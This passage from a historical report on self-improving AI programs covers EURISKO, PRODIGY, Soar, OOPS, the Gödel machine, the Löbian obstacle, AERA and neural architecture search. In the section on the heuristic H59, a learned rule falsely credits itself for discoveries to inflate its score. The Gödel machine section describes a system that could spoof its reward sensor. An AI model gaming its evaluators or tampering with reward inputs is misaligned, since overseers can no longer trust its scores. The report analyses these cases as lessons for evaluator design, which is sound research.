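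Heuristics now had the same form as other concepts, including a worth, so EURISKO could score, change or combine them. One heuristic, H12, had succeeded many times, and another recommended generalising anything with such a record. EURISKO changed an "and" to an "or" in H12's quick test. The new version passed the quick test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted the new version and wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace "and" with "or" in the condition of a heuristic. EURISKO followed each new rule only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept the rule about "and" and "or" permanently, along with a variant of another.

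EURISKO did change the way it made changes, but Lenat did not run a swap test, so it is unclear whether the new rules made it any better at finding heuristics. He also wrote the program's main control loop so that EURISKO could alter it, but every alteration caused bugs.

### Two fleets for a war game

EURISKO became famous for winning a game that Lenat had never played. In *Trillion Credit Squadron*, part of the science fiction game *Traveller*, each player spends a trillion credits designing a fleet of spaceships. A ship has about 50 parameters, most with about ten possible values, and a fleet can contain up to 100 different ships. The rules fill well over 100 pages. Lenat entered them by hand as 146 concepts and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, similar to what most human players brought to the tournament.

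EURISKO altered the fleet and simulated a battle against the earlier version. It compared the winner with the loser and proposed several general rules, each of which would have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against its records of past battles and designed more fleets to decide among the remaining rules. The first alterations were random, but later ones followed what the program had learned, for example that smaller ships with more armour did better.

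EURISKO ran overnight on one or more machines, using about 1,300 hours of computing time. Every morning Lenat reviewed the results, removed heuristics he thought wrong or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. EURISKO had produced all the innovative designs, but Lenat had recognised the value of some of them and removed errors that would have wasted a lot of time. In this report's terms, the simulator and Lenat were both evaluators, and Lenat was also part of the improver.

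The 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost 5 of 20. After four exchanges, the opponent had one ship left and EURISKO had 46. The fleet also included a tiny ship that no normal weapon could hit. EURISKO had found the idea when the winners of a battle could not destroy the losing fleet's only survivor, a lifeboat. In the final, Lenat pointed out that he could repeatedly leave this ship in front while the others withdrew for repairs, and his opponent resigned without firing.

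The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of the designs illegal or useless. But one general heuristic still worked: the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. It quickly led EURISKO to a ship with almost no defences, which had a key role in the new fleet. That fast, unarmoured fleet won again.

The tournaments tested the program against opponents that had played no part in its training, a test most systems of the time lacked. The 1982 win is also some evidence that knowledge from one search helped with the next. But it is hard to say how much of the success came from the learned heuristics. Lenat thought random search was unlikely to succeed in so large a space, but he did not report a trial in which random search also got 1,300 hours and a person to weed the results every morning. A similar but less extreme fleet took second place in 1981, so at least one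 human player had a similar idea.

Lenat also acknowledged that most of the program's discoveries were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. This was useful in the tournament but had little relevance to real navies.

### Chips, and the program's own code

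Lenat next applied EURISKO to computer chips with several layers of components, a field so new that it had no established rules of thumb. James Gibbons, an electronics expert at Stanford, judged the results. EURISKO began with the behaviour of electric charges in semiconductors and quickly reinvented well-known devices, including a standard type of transistor. Gibbons decided that this level was too low, so Lenat switched the program to the paths that current takes.

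A heuristic that favoured symmetry then led to a small device that computed two logical functions at once, NAND and OR. Copies of it could fill three-dimensional space, sharing parts with their neighbours. About one candidate in 500 was interesting, and the work took roughly ten times as much computing as designing the fleets. The program found designs that Lenat considered useful outside a game, though he reported no manufactured chip in his 1983 paper.

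EURISKO also examined parts of its own code. Lisp, the language it was written in, has two tests for whether two things are the same. EQUAL compares their contents, while the faster EQ only checks whether they are the same object in memory. EURISKO detected that whatever passes EQ also passes EQUAL, and began replacing one with the other in its own functions. Most of the replacements were useless or introduced errors, but a few improved the program. Lenat found that EURISKO did better on code that he had divided into small, labelled slots.

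### A heuristic that took the credit

One of the first heuristics EURISKO created, H59, soon reached a worth of 999, nearly the highest possible. Lenat could not see why at first. When he monitored it closely, he found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture.

EURISKO used the list to decide which heuristics deserved credit for a discovery. This crude method of credit assignment works only as long as the list is accurate. Once a heuristic could write to the list, its worth no longer measured whether it had helped. The program generated many heuristics and favoured those with high scores, so H59 could emerge without anyone giving it the aim of cheating. Writing to the list was an easier way to score highly than making discoveries.

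Lenat found this kind of fault hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguards he might add. He finally set aside a small part of the program that the rest could not modify. The episode is a good argument for putting the evaluator in the fixed part of a self-improving system. But protecting the formula that calculates worth would not have been enough, since H59 altered the records that went into the formula rather than the formula itself. Present-day agents have gamed their scores in similar ways.

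Another heuristic that EURISKO created was to delete every heuristic the program had made, on the premise that they were all terrible. This included the new heuristic itself, which happened to be one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

### Did AM work for the reasons Lenat gave?

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: a case study in AI methodology*, presented AM as an impressive program whose theoretical content was unclear. They argued that its techniques were obscure and that other researchers could not build on work of this sort. Lenat's account made AM look simple because it described the program as a short loop and a list of rules in plain English. But much of the difficulty may lie in turning those rules into code. For example, the rule "consider the inverse of an interesting function" doesn't specify how to compute the inverse.

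Lenat agreed with their general point and conceded that parts of the thesis were sloppy. He had often coded several of the listed rules as one large block, so by his count the program contained about 150 rules instead of the 242 in his appendix. He also accepted that the obscure parts mattered, because a basic source of AM's power was its ability to write small Lisp programs and test them.

Lenat and John Seely Brown, a researcher at Xerox, took up that question in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. The explanation, which Lenat's paper on EURISKO sets out in detail, is that AM was really searching among short Lisp programs, which are unusually likely to mean something in elementary mathematics. For example, AM defined a set of sets by testing that a thing is a set and that every member of it is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gives the definition of a list of lists, which is also a reasonable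 concept.

This kind of search gets much harder as definitions get longer. With a vocabulary of 20 building blocks, there are 8,000 possible strings of three blocks but about 10 trillion strings of ten. As AM ran, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and its changes to them rarely produced anything useful. Lenat's thesis attributed the problem to AM's lack of heuristics for its new concepts, but AM also lacked a language in which those concepts could be defined briefly.

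The explanation seems right to me, and it also accounts for the improvement in EURISKO when Lenat cut its heuristics into small slots.

This explanation came after the fact, however, and Lenat admitted that his criteria for a suitable subject were partly circular, because he had derived them from the successes and failures they were meant to explain. An experiment could have distinguished between the two explanations, for instance by giving AM the same heuristics and a less convenient language. In an online discussion, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to find out why it succeeded and failed.

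Independent work has been sparse. In *Discovery Systems*, an MIT working paper that moves from AM to his own program CYRANO, Haase (1987) observed that AM's promise had not been fulfilled and that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared. Nobody seems to have reproduced EURISKO's fleet results, and for decades outsiders could hardly have tried, because Lenat did not share the source code.

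Lenat died in August 2023. That November, White_Flame described finding the code in SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. Lenat's thesis had named AM's files, and a search for those names led to his old directories. In 2024 people showed EURISKO running again on a revived version of the Lisp system that Lenat had used. A run that once took 1,300 hours should now be fast enough to repeat many times, with and without the learned heuristics. Comparing those runs would be a much better test than the two tournaments, although a faithful repeat would still need somebody to do Lenat's morning pruning.

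### When learned rules cost more than they save

Even a correct rule can make a program perform worse, because the program has to keep checking whether the rule applies. Steven Minton studied this problem at Carnegie Mellon University with PRODIGY, a program that solved planning problems by searching through possible sequences of actions. After solving a problem, PRODIGY used explanation-based learning to work out why a choice had succeeded or failed and turn the explanation into a general rule for making such choices. The rules were sound, since they followed from knowledge already in the program. But *Analyzing the Utility Problem*, a chapter of Minton's 1988 book, starts from his observation that this kind of learning is not guaranteed to improve performance.

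Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, state the condition for a useful rule: its total benefits must exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. Per step of the search, this gives

utility = (saving per use × frequency of use) − matching cost

Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds whenever it applies, and it applies at one step in 50. It then saves an average of 4 milliseconds per step. If checking whether the rule applies takes 5 milliseconds at every step, learning it slows the program by 1 millisecond per step. With 300 such rules, each step takes 0.3 seconds longer than before any learning. If a simpler test cut the checking time to 1 millisecond, the same rule would save a net 3 milliseconds per step.

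PRODIGY estimated these quantities while it worked on training problems, so that it could discard rules that took more time to use than they saved. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, notes that most earlier systems of this type had not measured how much the knowledge they learned helped or hindered them. Evaluating rules was easier in PRODIGY than in EURISKO, because time is simpler to measure than interest. PRODIGY still had to judge rules in combination, since two rules that save the same work are not worth twice as much as one. Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, called Minton's book an excellent example of empirical research.

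Lenat had designed EURISKO to deal with part of the same problem. Its heuristics had a quick relevance test that ran before a slower one, and the program considered only the heuristics attached to the concept at hand or to more general concepts.

The time needed to check a single rule can also rise very steeply. Soar, a problem-solving system developed by John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, stored the result of each solved subproblem as a new rule, called a chunk. Some chunks took longer to check than solving the subproblem again would have taken. For example, if a chunk describes a six-step route through a network in which every junction has four exits, Soar may have to examine 4⁶ = 4,096 possible routes to find out whether the chunk applies.

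Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom called the learned rules that took Soar too long to check "expensive chunks". In 1990 they proposed restricting the language in which Soar described its problems, so that each condition in a chunk could match in only one way. The time needed to check a chunk then grew only in proportion to its number of conditions. But each chunk covered fewer situations, so Soar had to learn more of them.

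## Self-modifying learners and the Gödel machine, 1987–2013

According to Ren and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber stressed in his 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich that EURISKO had depended heavily on Lenat's pruning. Schmidhuber and his colleagues spent much of the next 25 years looking for ways a machine could evaluate its own changes.

### Evolving the procedure that evolves programs

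Genetic programming starts with a population of random programs, runs each on a task and keeps the best. It then makes a new generation by altering the survivors at random (mutation) and swapping pieces between them (crossover). People write the rules for mutation and crossover, and these rules don't change during the run.

Schmidhuber's thesis proposed evolving those rules as well. Programs at the bottom level work on the task. Programs at the second level take these programs as input and output altered versions, replacing fixed mutation and crossover. They might, for example, evolve to change how many times a loop repeats but not its contents, which would avoid many useless offspring. Because the second-level programs are programs too, a third level can alter them, and so on.

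A program at a higher level is only as good as the programs it produces, so judging it takes a lot of computation. Suppose that judging one mutation procedure takes 100 runs of the task. Judging a third-level program by trying 100 of the mutation procedures it produces would then take 10,000 runs, and each further level would multiply the number of runs by 100.

The hierarchy has no natural top, but a computer can hold only finitely many programs, so in any real run a fixed rule has to alter the programs at the highest level and another has to distribute the credit. As Ashby argued, adding a level moves the fixed part up without removing it. Letting a program alter itself, including the part that does the altering, avoids the need to stack levels. The thesis also contained a self-referential design of this kind, which borrowed from the computer scientist John Holland's artificial economies,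 in which rules pay one another for helping to earn a reward.

### The success-story algorithm

Between 1994 and 1997, Schmidhuber and colleagues, including Jieyu Zhao and Marco Wiering, built learners with only one level. Each learner picks its next instruction at random, according to a table of probabilities. Some instructions act on the world, for instance by moving the learner forward. Others change the probabilities in the table, including their own, so the learner can change how it modifies itself.

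Most such changes do harm, so the researchers added a fixed rule for undoing them, called the success-story algorithm. Before each change, the algorithm saves the old probabilities on a stack, together with the time and the total reward so far. At later checks, which the learner's own program can schedule, reward per unit of time must have been higher since each surviving change than since the one before it:

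R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(v₁))/(t − v₁) < … < (R(t) − R(vₖ))/(t − vₖ)

Here R(t) is the total reward up to the present time, t, and v₁ to vₖ are the times of the surviving changes, oldest first. If the newest change breaks the chain, the algorithm restores the probabilities from before that change and checks again. It stops when the chain holds or no changes are left.

Suppose a learner makes three changes in 40 hours:

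| Hours | Points earned | Total points | Change made at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 10 | 10 | A |
| 10–20 | 20 | 30 | B |
| 20–30 | 30 | 60 | C |
| 30–40 | 6 | 66 | None |

At hour 20, the learner has earned 2 points an hour since A and 1.5 overall, so A stays. At hour 30, the rates are 3 since B, 2.5 since A and 2 overall, so both changes stay. At hour 40, the rate since C is only 0.6, compared with 1.8 since B, so the algorithm undoes C. It then undoes B as well, because 1.8 is less than the 1.87 since A. A stays, because 1.87 is more than the overall rate of 1.65.

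The algorithm removes B, even though the learner's best ten hours came straight after it, because the rate since B includes the bad hours after C. If the learner had earned 15 points in the last ten hours instead of 6, the rate would have been 2.25 points per hour since B and 2.17 since A, and the algorithm would have removed only C.

So the algorithm evaluates a change by everything that follows it, including later changes. A change can therefore be kept because it led to better changes later, which is the kind of credit that recursive self-improvement needs. Counting C's results against B makes sense if B caused C, for instance by making reckless changes more likely. But if C was an accident, the algorithm still counts those results against B, even though B did not cause them.

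The algorithm compares the learner's performance with its own past performance, not with that of an unchanged copy running over the same period. If the task becomes easier for an unrelated reason, the algorithm keeps useless changes, and if the task becomes harder, it may discard good ones. A swap test would show whether the change or the task was responsible, but a learner that runs only once cannot repeat the same period.

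The researchers tested the algorithm in simulations, including mazes in which the learner could observe only its immediate surroundings. In a more complicated task, two agents shared a space with locked doors. One had to find a key and open a door for the other, which then had to find a second key and open the way to the goal. They received a reward only when one of them reached the goal. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) reports that learners of this type solved a complex task through self-modification alone, in an environment with far more possible states than most in the literature.

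### Solving problems in order

Schmidhuber's next system, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), has a guarantee that the success-story algorithm lacks, about how quickly a learner will find useful changes. The guarantee applies to a series of problems whose answers a computer can check. Schmidhuber circulated OOPS in 2002 and published it in a journal in 2004.

OOPS builds on a search method that the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973. Levin's method gives every possible program a probability, usually higher for shorter programs, and a proportional share of the computing time. It starts with a small time budget and doubles it whenever no program succeeds. If the right program has a probability of one in a million and needs 1,000 steps, the search finds it within a few billion steps. The search starts from scratch on every new problem.

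OOPS stores each successful program permanently. On the next problem, it spends half its time on extensions of its latest successful program and half on new programs, which can copy or run any stored program. While OOPS is still writing a program, the instructions already written can change the probabilities of those that follow, and so redirect the search for the rest of the program.

Schmidhuber tested the system on the Towers of Hanoi in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a stopover and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and more than a billion for 30. Earlier learning programs had managed up to five disks, and standard planning programs tended to fail above 15.

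OOPS could not get past three disks in a week of computing on an ordinary PC. Schmidhuber therefore first gave it an easier problem, writing n ones followed by n twos for every n up to 30. It solved the first five cases with increasingly clumsy programs. On the sixth, after about 0.3 days, it found a short recursive program (one that calls itself) that worked for all 30.

OOPS then went back to the puzzle. It solved the one-disk case in under a millisecond, but two disks took more than a day. By about the third day it had found a ten-instruction program that solved the puzzle for three disks. The same program worked for any number of disks, and OOPS used it to solve every case up to 30. The whole run took four days.

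The earlier problem helped because the first three of the ten instructions raise the probability of every instruction in the recursive program that OOPS had stored. These include the instructions for defining and calling a procedure, which the puzzle also needs. The full ten-instruction program had a probability of about 1 in 11 billion, compared with about 1 in 22 trillion for the other seven instructions alone. Schmidhuber put the speed-up at roughly 1,000 times.

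This is good evidence by the field's standards, because the trained system beat the untrained one with less computing time, and a program found for the three-disk case also worked on 27 larger cases. OOPS also used an earlier result to change its search method, but the change lasted only while it wrote one program. The division of time, the storage rule and the test for success stayed fixed.

But Schmidhuber had helped the system a good deal. He chose an easier problem that would teach it recursion. He also supplied instructions for moving a disk and for swapping the roles of two pegs, and raised the starting probabilities of instructions he expected to be useful. He calculated that if he had supplied only the seven instructions the solution needs, all equally likely, the solution's probability would have been 1 in 820,000. By that measure, a well-chosen starting language would have helped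 more than the system's own experience did.

Schmidhuber also expected useful code to become harder to find as the store filled up. Minton had run into a similar problem with learned rules in PRODIGY.

### A machine that must prove its changes pay

OOPS needs problems on which it can test one program after another. A robot that has to earn as much reward as possible over its lifetime cannot do this, because a single full test would take its whole lifetime. In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed replacing tests with proofs in a design he called the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel.

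A Gödel machine contains a list of axioms, statements it may use without proof. They describe:

- how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- what each action costs, and which inputs count as reward;
- how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs;
- the ordinary rules of arithmetic, probability and text handling;
- the initial contents of the memory, including the whole initial program;
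- the utility function, u, which measures how well the machine is doing.

A program can contain its own description without circularity, much as von Neumann's automaton could carry the instruction for building itself. A typical utility function is the expected total reward from the present time, t, to the end of the machine's life, T:

u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

The initial program has two parts that run in parallel. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as an existing learning method. The other is a proof searcher, which tries out programs that construct proofs and divides its time among them using Levin's method. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines or recording something the machine has observed in its own memory, so they cannot write down an invalid step.

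The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof of this statement, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

u(switch to the new program at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. Once the searcher finds a proof, the machine runs the new program, which may rewrite any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher.

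The machine must prove that switching to the new program now would earn more than leaving the proof searcher running, which might find a better rewrite later. Suppose a machine has 100 days left and earns 10 points a day. A rewrite would raise this to 11 points a day but delete the proof searcher. The rewrite would earn 1,100 points, against 1,000 for a machine that never changes. But if the searcher would find a rewrite tomorrow that earns 15 points a day, waiting would earn 10 + (99 × 15) = 1,495 points. The theorem that switching now earns more is then false, and if the axioms are true, the machine cannot prove it.

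The option of not switching therefore includes any rewrite the searcher might find later. Any rewrite that passes is better than waiting for an alternative, so Schmidhuber calls it globally optimal. This holds only relative to the machine's current axioms, utility function and searcher. A much better program may exist that the searcher would never find.

The proof must also account for any further rewrites the new program would make. It can therefore count the improvements that a better proof searcher would lead to before they happen, whereas the success-story algorithm can credit a change only after the rewards arrive. In theory, the Gödel machine was the most complete form of recursive self-improvement proposed until then, because each change comes with a proof about the machine's whole future.

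A Gödel machine can replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old one. In such a machine, EURISKO's heuristic H59, which raised its own score by adding its name to the list of discoverers, would have gained nothing by doing so. A badly chosen reward would still be a problem. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 points whenever two particular input digits are both 1. If the machine found a way to make its sensor send those digits, it might have a valid proof that it should. Schmidhuber notes that if repeating one action earns the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

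### Why it has stayed on paper

The simplest obstacle is the time it takes to find proofs. Suppose the shortest program that constructs a useful proof has 20 instructions, drawn from 73 equally likely ones, the number OOPS had in the Hanoi experiment. Its probability is about 1 in 2 × 10³⁷. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40 times the age of the universe to run 2 × 10³⁷ steps. Levin's guarantee still holds, because the delay is a fixed factor that does not grow with the size of the problem, but the factor is far too large for the search to be practical.

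Better axioms would shorten the proofs, but Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues point out in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) that providing them requires tremendous foresight from the programmer. Schmidhuber's example of a short proof involves a world where pressing a lever always brings a reward, and an initial program that prepares for a long time before acting. With a simple set of axioms, the machine can prove that it should stop preparing and press the lever. But a programmer who could describe a real task that completely might not need a Gödel machine to solve it.

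The description of the environment is therefore hard to get right. The axioms need not predict everything, because they can specify a set of possible probability distributions. If that set is very broad, the machine will find few rewrites that it can prove useful. A narrower set allows more proofs, but their conclusions may be wrong about the real world.

The machine also ignores every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, people cannot do much either. In practice, the machine will more often miss an improvement because it runs out of time or memory.

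That reply seems too quick, because programmers regularly adopt changes that worked in tests without proving that they will keep working. A defender can answer that a Gödel machine may use test results too, since it can record observations as theorems and apply the rules of probability to them. But the environment axioms must then specify how past results bear on future ones, which brings back the problem of describing the world.

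In 2012 Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber published "Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation". They concentrated on a programming language in which a running program can inspect and change all of itself, including its unfinished work. A Gödel machine needs both such a language and a proof searcher that finds useful rewrites, but they did not get as far as building the searcher. Both men also co-wrote "Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement", which stated in December 2013 that no Gödel machine existed.

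### The Löbian obstacle

A machine that requires proof before it modifies itself has trouble proving that its successor can be trusted, even with unlimited computing time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in their 2013 paper "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle".

Suppose an agent, A, wants to build a faster agent, B. Both use the same formal system, T, and act only when they can prove in T that the action is safe. B will meet situations that A cannot foresee, so A has to approve B's way of deciding instead of each decision. The trouble arises as follows:

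1. Before building B, A must prove in T that whatever B does will be safe.
2. A can inspect B's program and prove that B takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe.
3. A can therefore prove that if B takes action b, then T proves "b is safe".
4. To conclude that b really is safe, A also needs the statement "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
5. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only if T can prove S itself.
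6. A can therefore get the statement in step 4 only for actions that T can already prove safe without relying on B. It cannot get it for all of B's possible actions at once.

Adding the missing principle to T does not help. If T could prove "if T proves S, then S" for every statement S, by Löb's theorem it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A machine that relied on T's proofs would then approve any action.

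For example, if S is "0 = 1", then "if T proves S, then S" means that T never proves 0 = 1, which is the same as T being consistent. Gödel had already shown that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, which people may accept but the machine cannot prove from those axioms.

A can still approve some self-modifications despite the obstacle. For example, it can adopt a faster sorting routine that provably gives the same output, because this does not require trusting B's proofs in general. The obstacle arises when a rewrite hands future decisions to a new reasoner as strong as the old one.

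One way around this problem is a ladder of formal systems. T₂ consists of T₁ plus an axiom that everything T₁ proves is true, T₃ does the same for T₂, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. But each generation reasons in a weaker system than its parent, and after 99 handovers the agent uses T₁ and can't approve another successor on the ladder. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered systems in which the descent never ends. These allow an endless line of successors, but they need unusual axioms that the designers may have no independent reason to believe.

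Another approach replaces certainty with probability. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can hold beliefs about its own probabilities with arbitrarily small errors. They proved that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists, but gave no practical way to compute it.

A could also check B's proof before each of B's actions. This fully meets A's safety criterion, because A proves every step itself. But B can't act faster than A can check, and A has to keep running for as long as B does.

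People delegate decisions without ever having proved that their own reasoning is sound. The lack of such a proof is a serious problem for a design whose safety depends entirely on proof, but it is much less clear that it matters for systems that accept a change because it has worked.

### Continual testing instead of proof

Later builders of self-improving systems mostly relied on testing instead of proof. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) notes that practical self-improving systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical approximations. Despite its name, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent of the 2020s, relies on benchmark scores.

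Nivel and colleagues had made the same choice in 2013. Their architecture, AERA, starts from a small "seed" of code and goals supplied by its designers, though it is a much more modest proposal than Yudkowsky's seed AI. Its knowledge consists of many small models, each a rule that one event leads to another, such as that if a hand holding a cube moves, the cube moves too. AERA runs a model forwards to make predictions and backwards to turn a goal, such as moving the cube, into a smaller goal, such as taking hold of it first.

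AERA learns from surprises. When a prediction fails or it reaches a goal unexpectedly, it looks through recent events for possible causes and writes new models that would explain what happened. It then keeps a success rate for each model:

success rate = number of successes / number of trials

The system uses reliable models more often and deletes those that perform too badly. A new model starts with low reliability, so it has little influence until evidence accumulates in its favour. Nivel and colleagues argue that the system therefore needs no proof that a change is safe. It never replaces itself all at once, and it can remove a bad part after that part has caused trouble.

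This is a reasonable argument when mistakes do little harm. But testing finds a bad model only after the system has used it, and reverting to the previous version won't repair a robot that has driven off a cliff. A proof could in principle have prevented the accident. The paper also acknowledges that a deceptive environment could make the system's rewrites useless.

The system is "bounded" because its time, memory and knowledge are limited, and because it may not rewrite some of its parts. The program that runs the models stays fixed. The designers also kept the system from rewriting how it manages its motivations, since changes there might let it break the constraints they had set.

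The team demonstrated a prototype called S1 in simulated video interviews. Two people sat at separate screens and saw each other as animated figures with a table of objects between them. S1 received their words, the rhythm and pitch of their speech, and their head and hand movements. After watching for a while, it took over as either interviewer or interviewee.

In the first experiment, the interviewer asked the interviewee to move coloured cubes and spheres, with instructions such as "put it there". The seed already contained the basic actions and their effects. S1 observed for about two and a half minutes, or 17 turns, and then played both roles without an error. It had learned that "there" goes with a pointing gesture, and that an interviewer can get an object moved by asking.

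In the second, harder experiment, the participants used a vocabulary of 100 words to discuss how to recycle objects such as a glass bottle and an aluminium can. S1 started with no grammar. It watched about 20 hours of conversation, some 8,000 turns, before it could play both interviewer and interviewee, and again the researchers found no errors. In another trial, the interviewee deliberately gave long answers, which S1 had never seen. S1 interrupted because it predicted that the interview would otherwise run over its time limit.

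The interruption is the best evidence that S1 had learned more than a fixed sequence. The claim of zero errors has weaker support. In the first experiment, the participants were two of the system's developers, and in the second, the researchers tested S1 with one of the people it had watched. They judged errors by inspecting the videos and reported no results for a competing learning method. They argue that S1's skills should carry over to other people, because the participants had no script, but they did not test this with strangers.

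The demonstration also provides little evidence about whether AERA's self-improvement is recursive. Better models help AERA decide which events deserve attention, which should help it learn further models. AERA also records its own activity, so in principle it could learn when to change settings such as the threshold for deleting a model. The team had built this ability but did not use it in S1. They also did not report whether S1 came to learn faster. They could have tested this by giving the recycling interviews to two copies, one with the models from the first experiment and one with only the original seed, and comparing how long each had to watch.

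## Automated search for networks and learning rules, 2016–2022

While the AERA team was building S1, many other researchers were turning to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Training determined the networks' weights, but people still decided how many layers to use, how to connect them and what rule adjusted the weights. From 2016 on, researchers, many of them at Google, automated parts of this design work. Each project searched for one kind of component, using a search method and a score that people had fixed in advance, so its gains were easy to measure. None of the projects tried to build a machine that could rewrite all of itself.

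### A network that designs networks

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one neural network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks. Their main test was CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. For each layer, the controller chose the number of filters (small grids of weights that slide across the picture to detect patterns) and their height and width. Each choice had four options, so a layer had 64 possible forms and a 15-layer network had about 10²⁷, not counting the ways to connect the layers.

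The system trained each proposed network on 45,000 pictures and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. The reward was this accuracy cubed, which exaggerates differences near the top. Going from 90% to 95% raises the accuracy by about 6% but the reward by about 18%. The controller then changed its own weights:

change in weights ∝ (R − b) × gradient of log P

R is the reward, b is a running average of earlier results, and P is the probability the controller had given to the choices it made. If a network did better than average, the controller became more likely to repeat all the choices that produced it. Good and bad choices in the same network therefore got equal credit, as Friedberg's instructions had. The method probably worked better than Friedberg's points because most combinations of layers can learn something, so even a poor network got an informative reward.

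The controller tried 12,800 networks, with 800 graphics processors (GPUs) training 800 at a time. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), the experiments lasted two weeks.

The best network had 39 layers and got 4.47% of the test pictures wrong. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, and the error fell to 3.65%. The best comparable network designed by people had an error of 3.74%. The difference is nine pictures out of 10,000, which is less than the standard error of either score, about 19 pictures. Another human design had already reached 3.46%. Zoph and Le had also fixed the positions of two special layers and tuned the training settings after the search, so the controller had some human help in roughly matching the best human designers.

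The evidence from language is better. The controller designed a component for predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. A model using it reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Zoph and Le then put the component into Google's translation system, and the translations improved slightly without any retuning, even though engineers had tuned the system for a different component.

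The controller got better at proposing networks, but its design, its learning rule and the options it could choose from stayed fixed. None of the 12,800 networks was used as a controller, so finding a better network could not speed up the search for the next one.

### How well random search does

Zoph and Le compared their controller with random choice on the language task, and the controller did better. Later papers often compared their methods with too few random networks. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) noted that one leading method was compared with a single random network, and another with 8 on the language task and 24 on CIFAR-10.

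For a fair comparison, they gave random search about as much computing time as DARTS, one of the best methods of the period. Their program trained many random networks briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those for four times as long, and repeated this. It tried over 300 networks on the language task and over 700 on the image task. They also tested random search with weight sharing, in which all the candidates use one common set of weights, so the program does not have to train each from scratch. ENAS, a successor to the 2016 method that needed much less computing, also shared weights.

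| Method | CIFAR-10 error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier random baseline | 3.29% | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| ENAS, as published | 2.89% (best result) | 56.3 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 55.9 |

The other CIFAR-10 figures are averages over repeated training runs. The best result for random search with early stopping was 2.85%, about the same as ENAS and only slightly worse than DARTS. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the weight-sharing search with different random numbers, the perplexity was 56.5 instead of 55.5, a bigger difference than most of the gaps between methods. A human-designed network beat everything in the table, with a perplexity of 54.4. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent papers, and none had published enough for others to reproduce its results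 exactly.

Random search does well when good candidates are common, and people had chosen the building blocks to make them common. Much of the credit for the automated designs therefore belonged to the people who chose those blocks. Li and Talwalkar did not rerun the 2016 search, which used different building blocks, so the controller may well have helped there. But after their paper, researchers who credited a discovery to a more sophisticated search method needed to compare it with random search using the same total compute.

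The search spaces had also been getting smaller. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), a follow-up to the 2016 work, the controller designed only two small blocks, making about 50 choices in all. By 2018, one ENAS search took about half a day on a single GPU. Architecture search became an ordinary engineering tool, but it did not produce the transformer, the most important design of the period, which people at Google designed in 2017. Most of today's language models are variants of it.

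### Evolving a learning algorithm from arithmetic

An obvious way to test how much earlier results depended on the menu was to remove it. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for whole learning algorithms built from 65 basic operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a list of numbers by a table. The operations excluded anything beyond school mathematics, including calculus, which ordinary training relies on.

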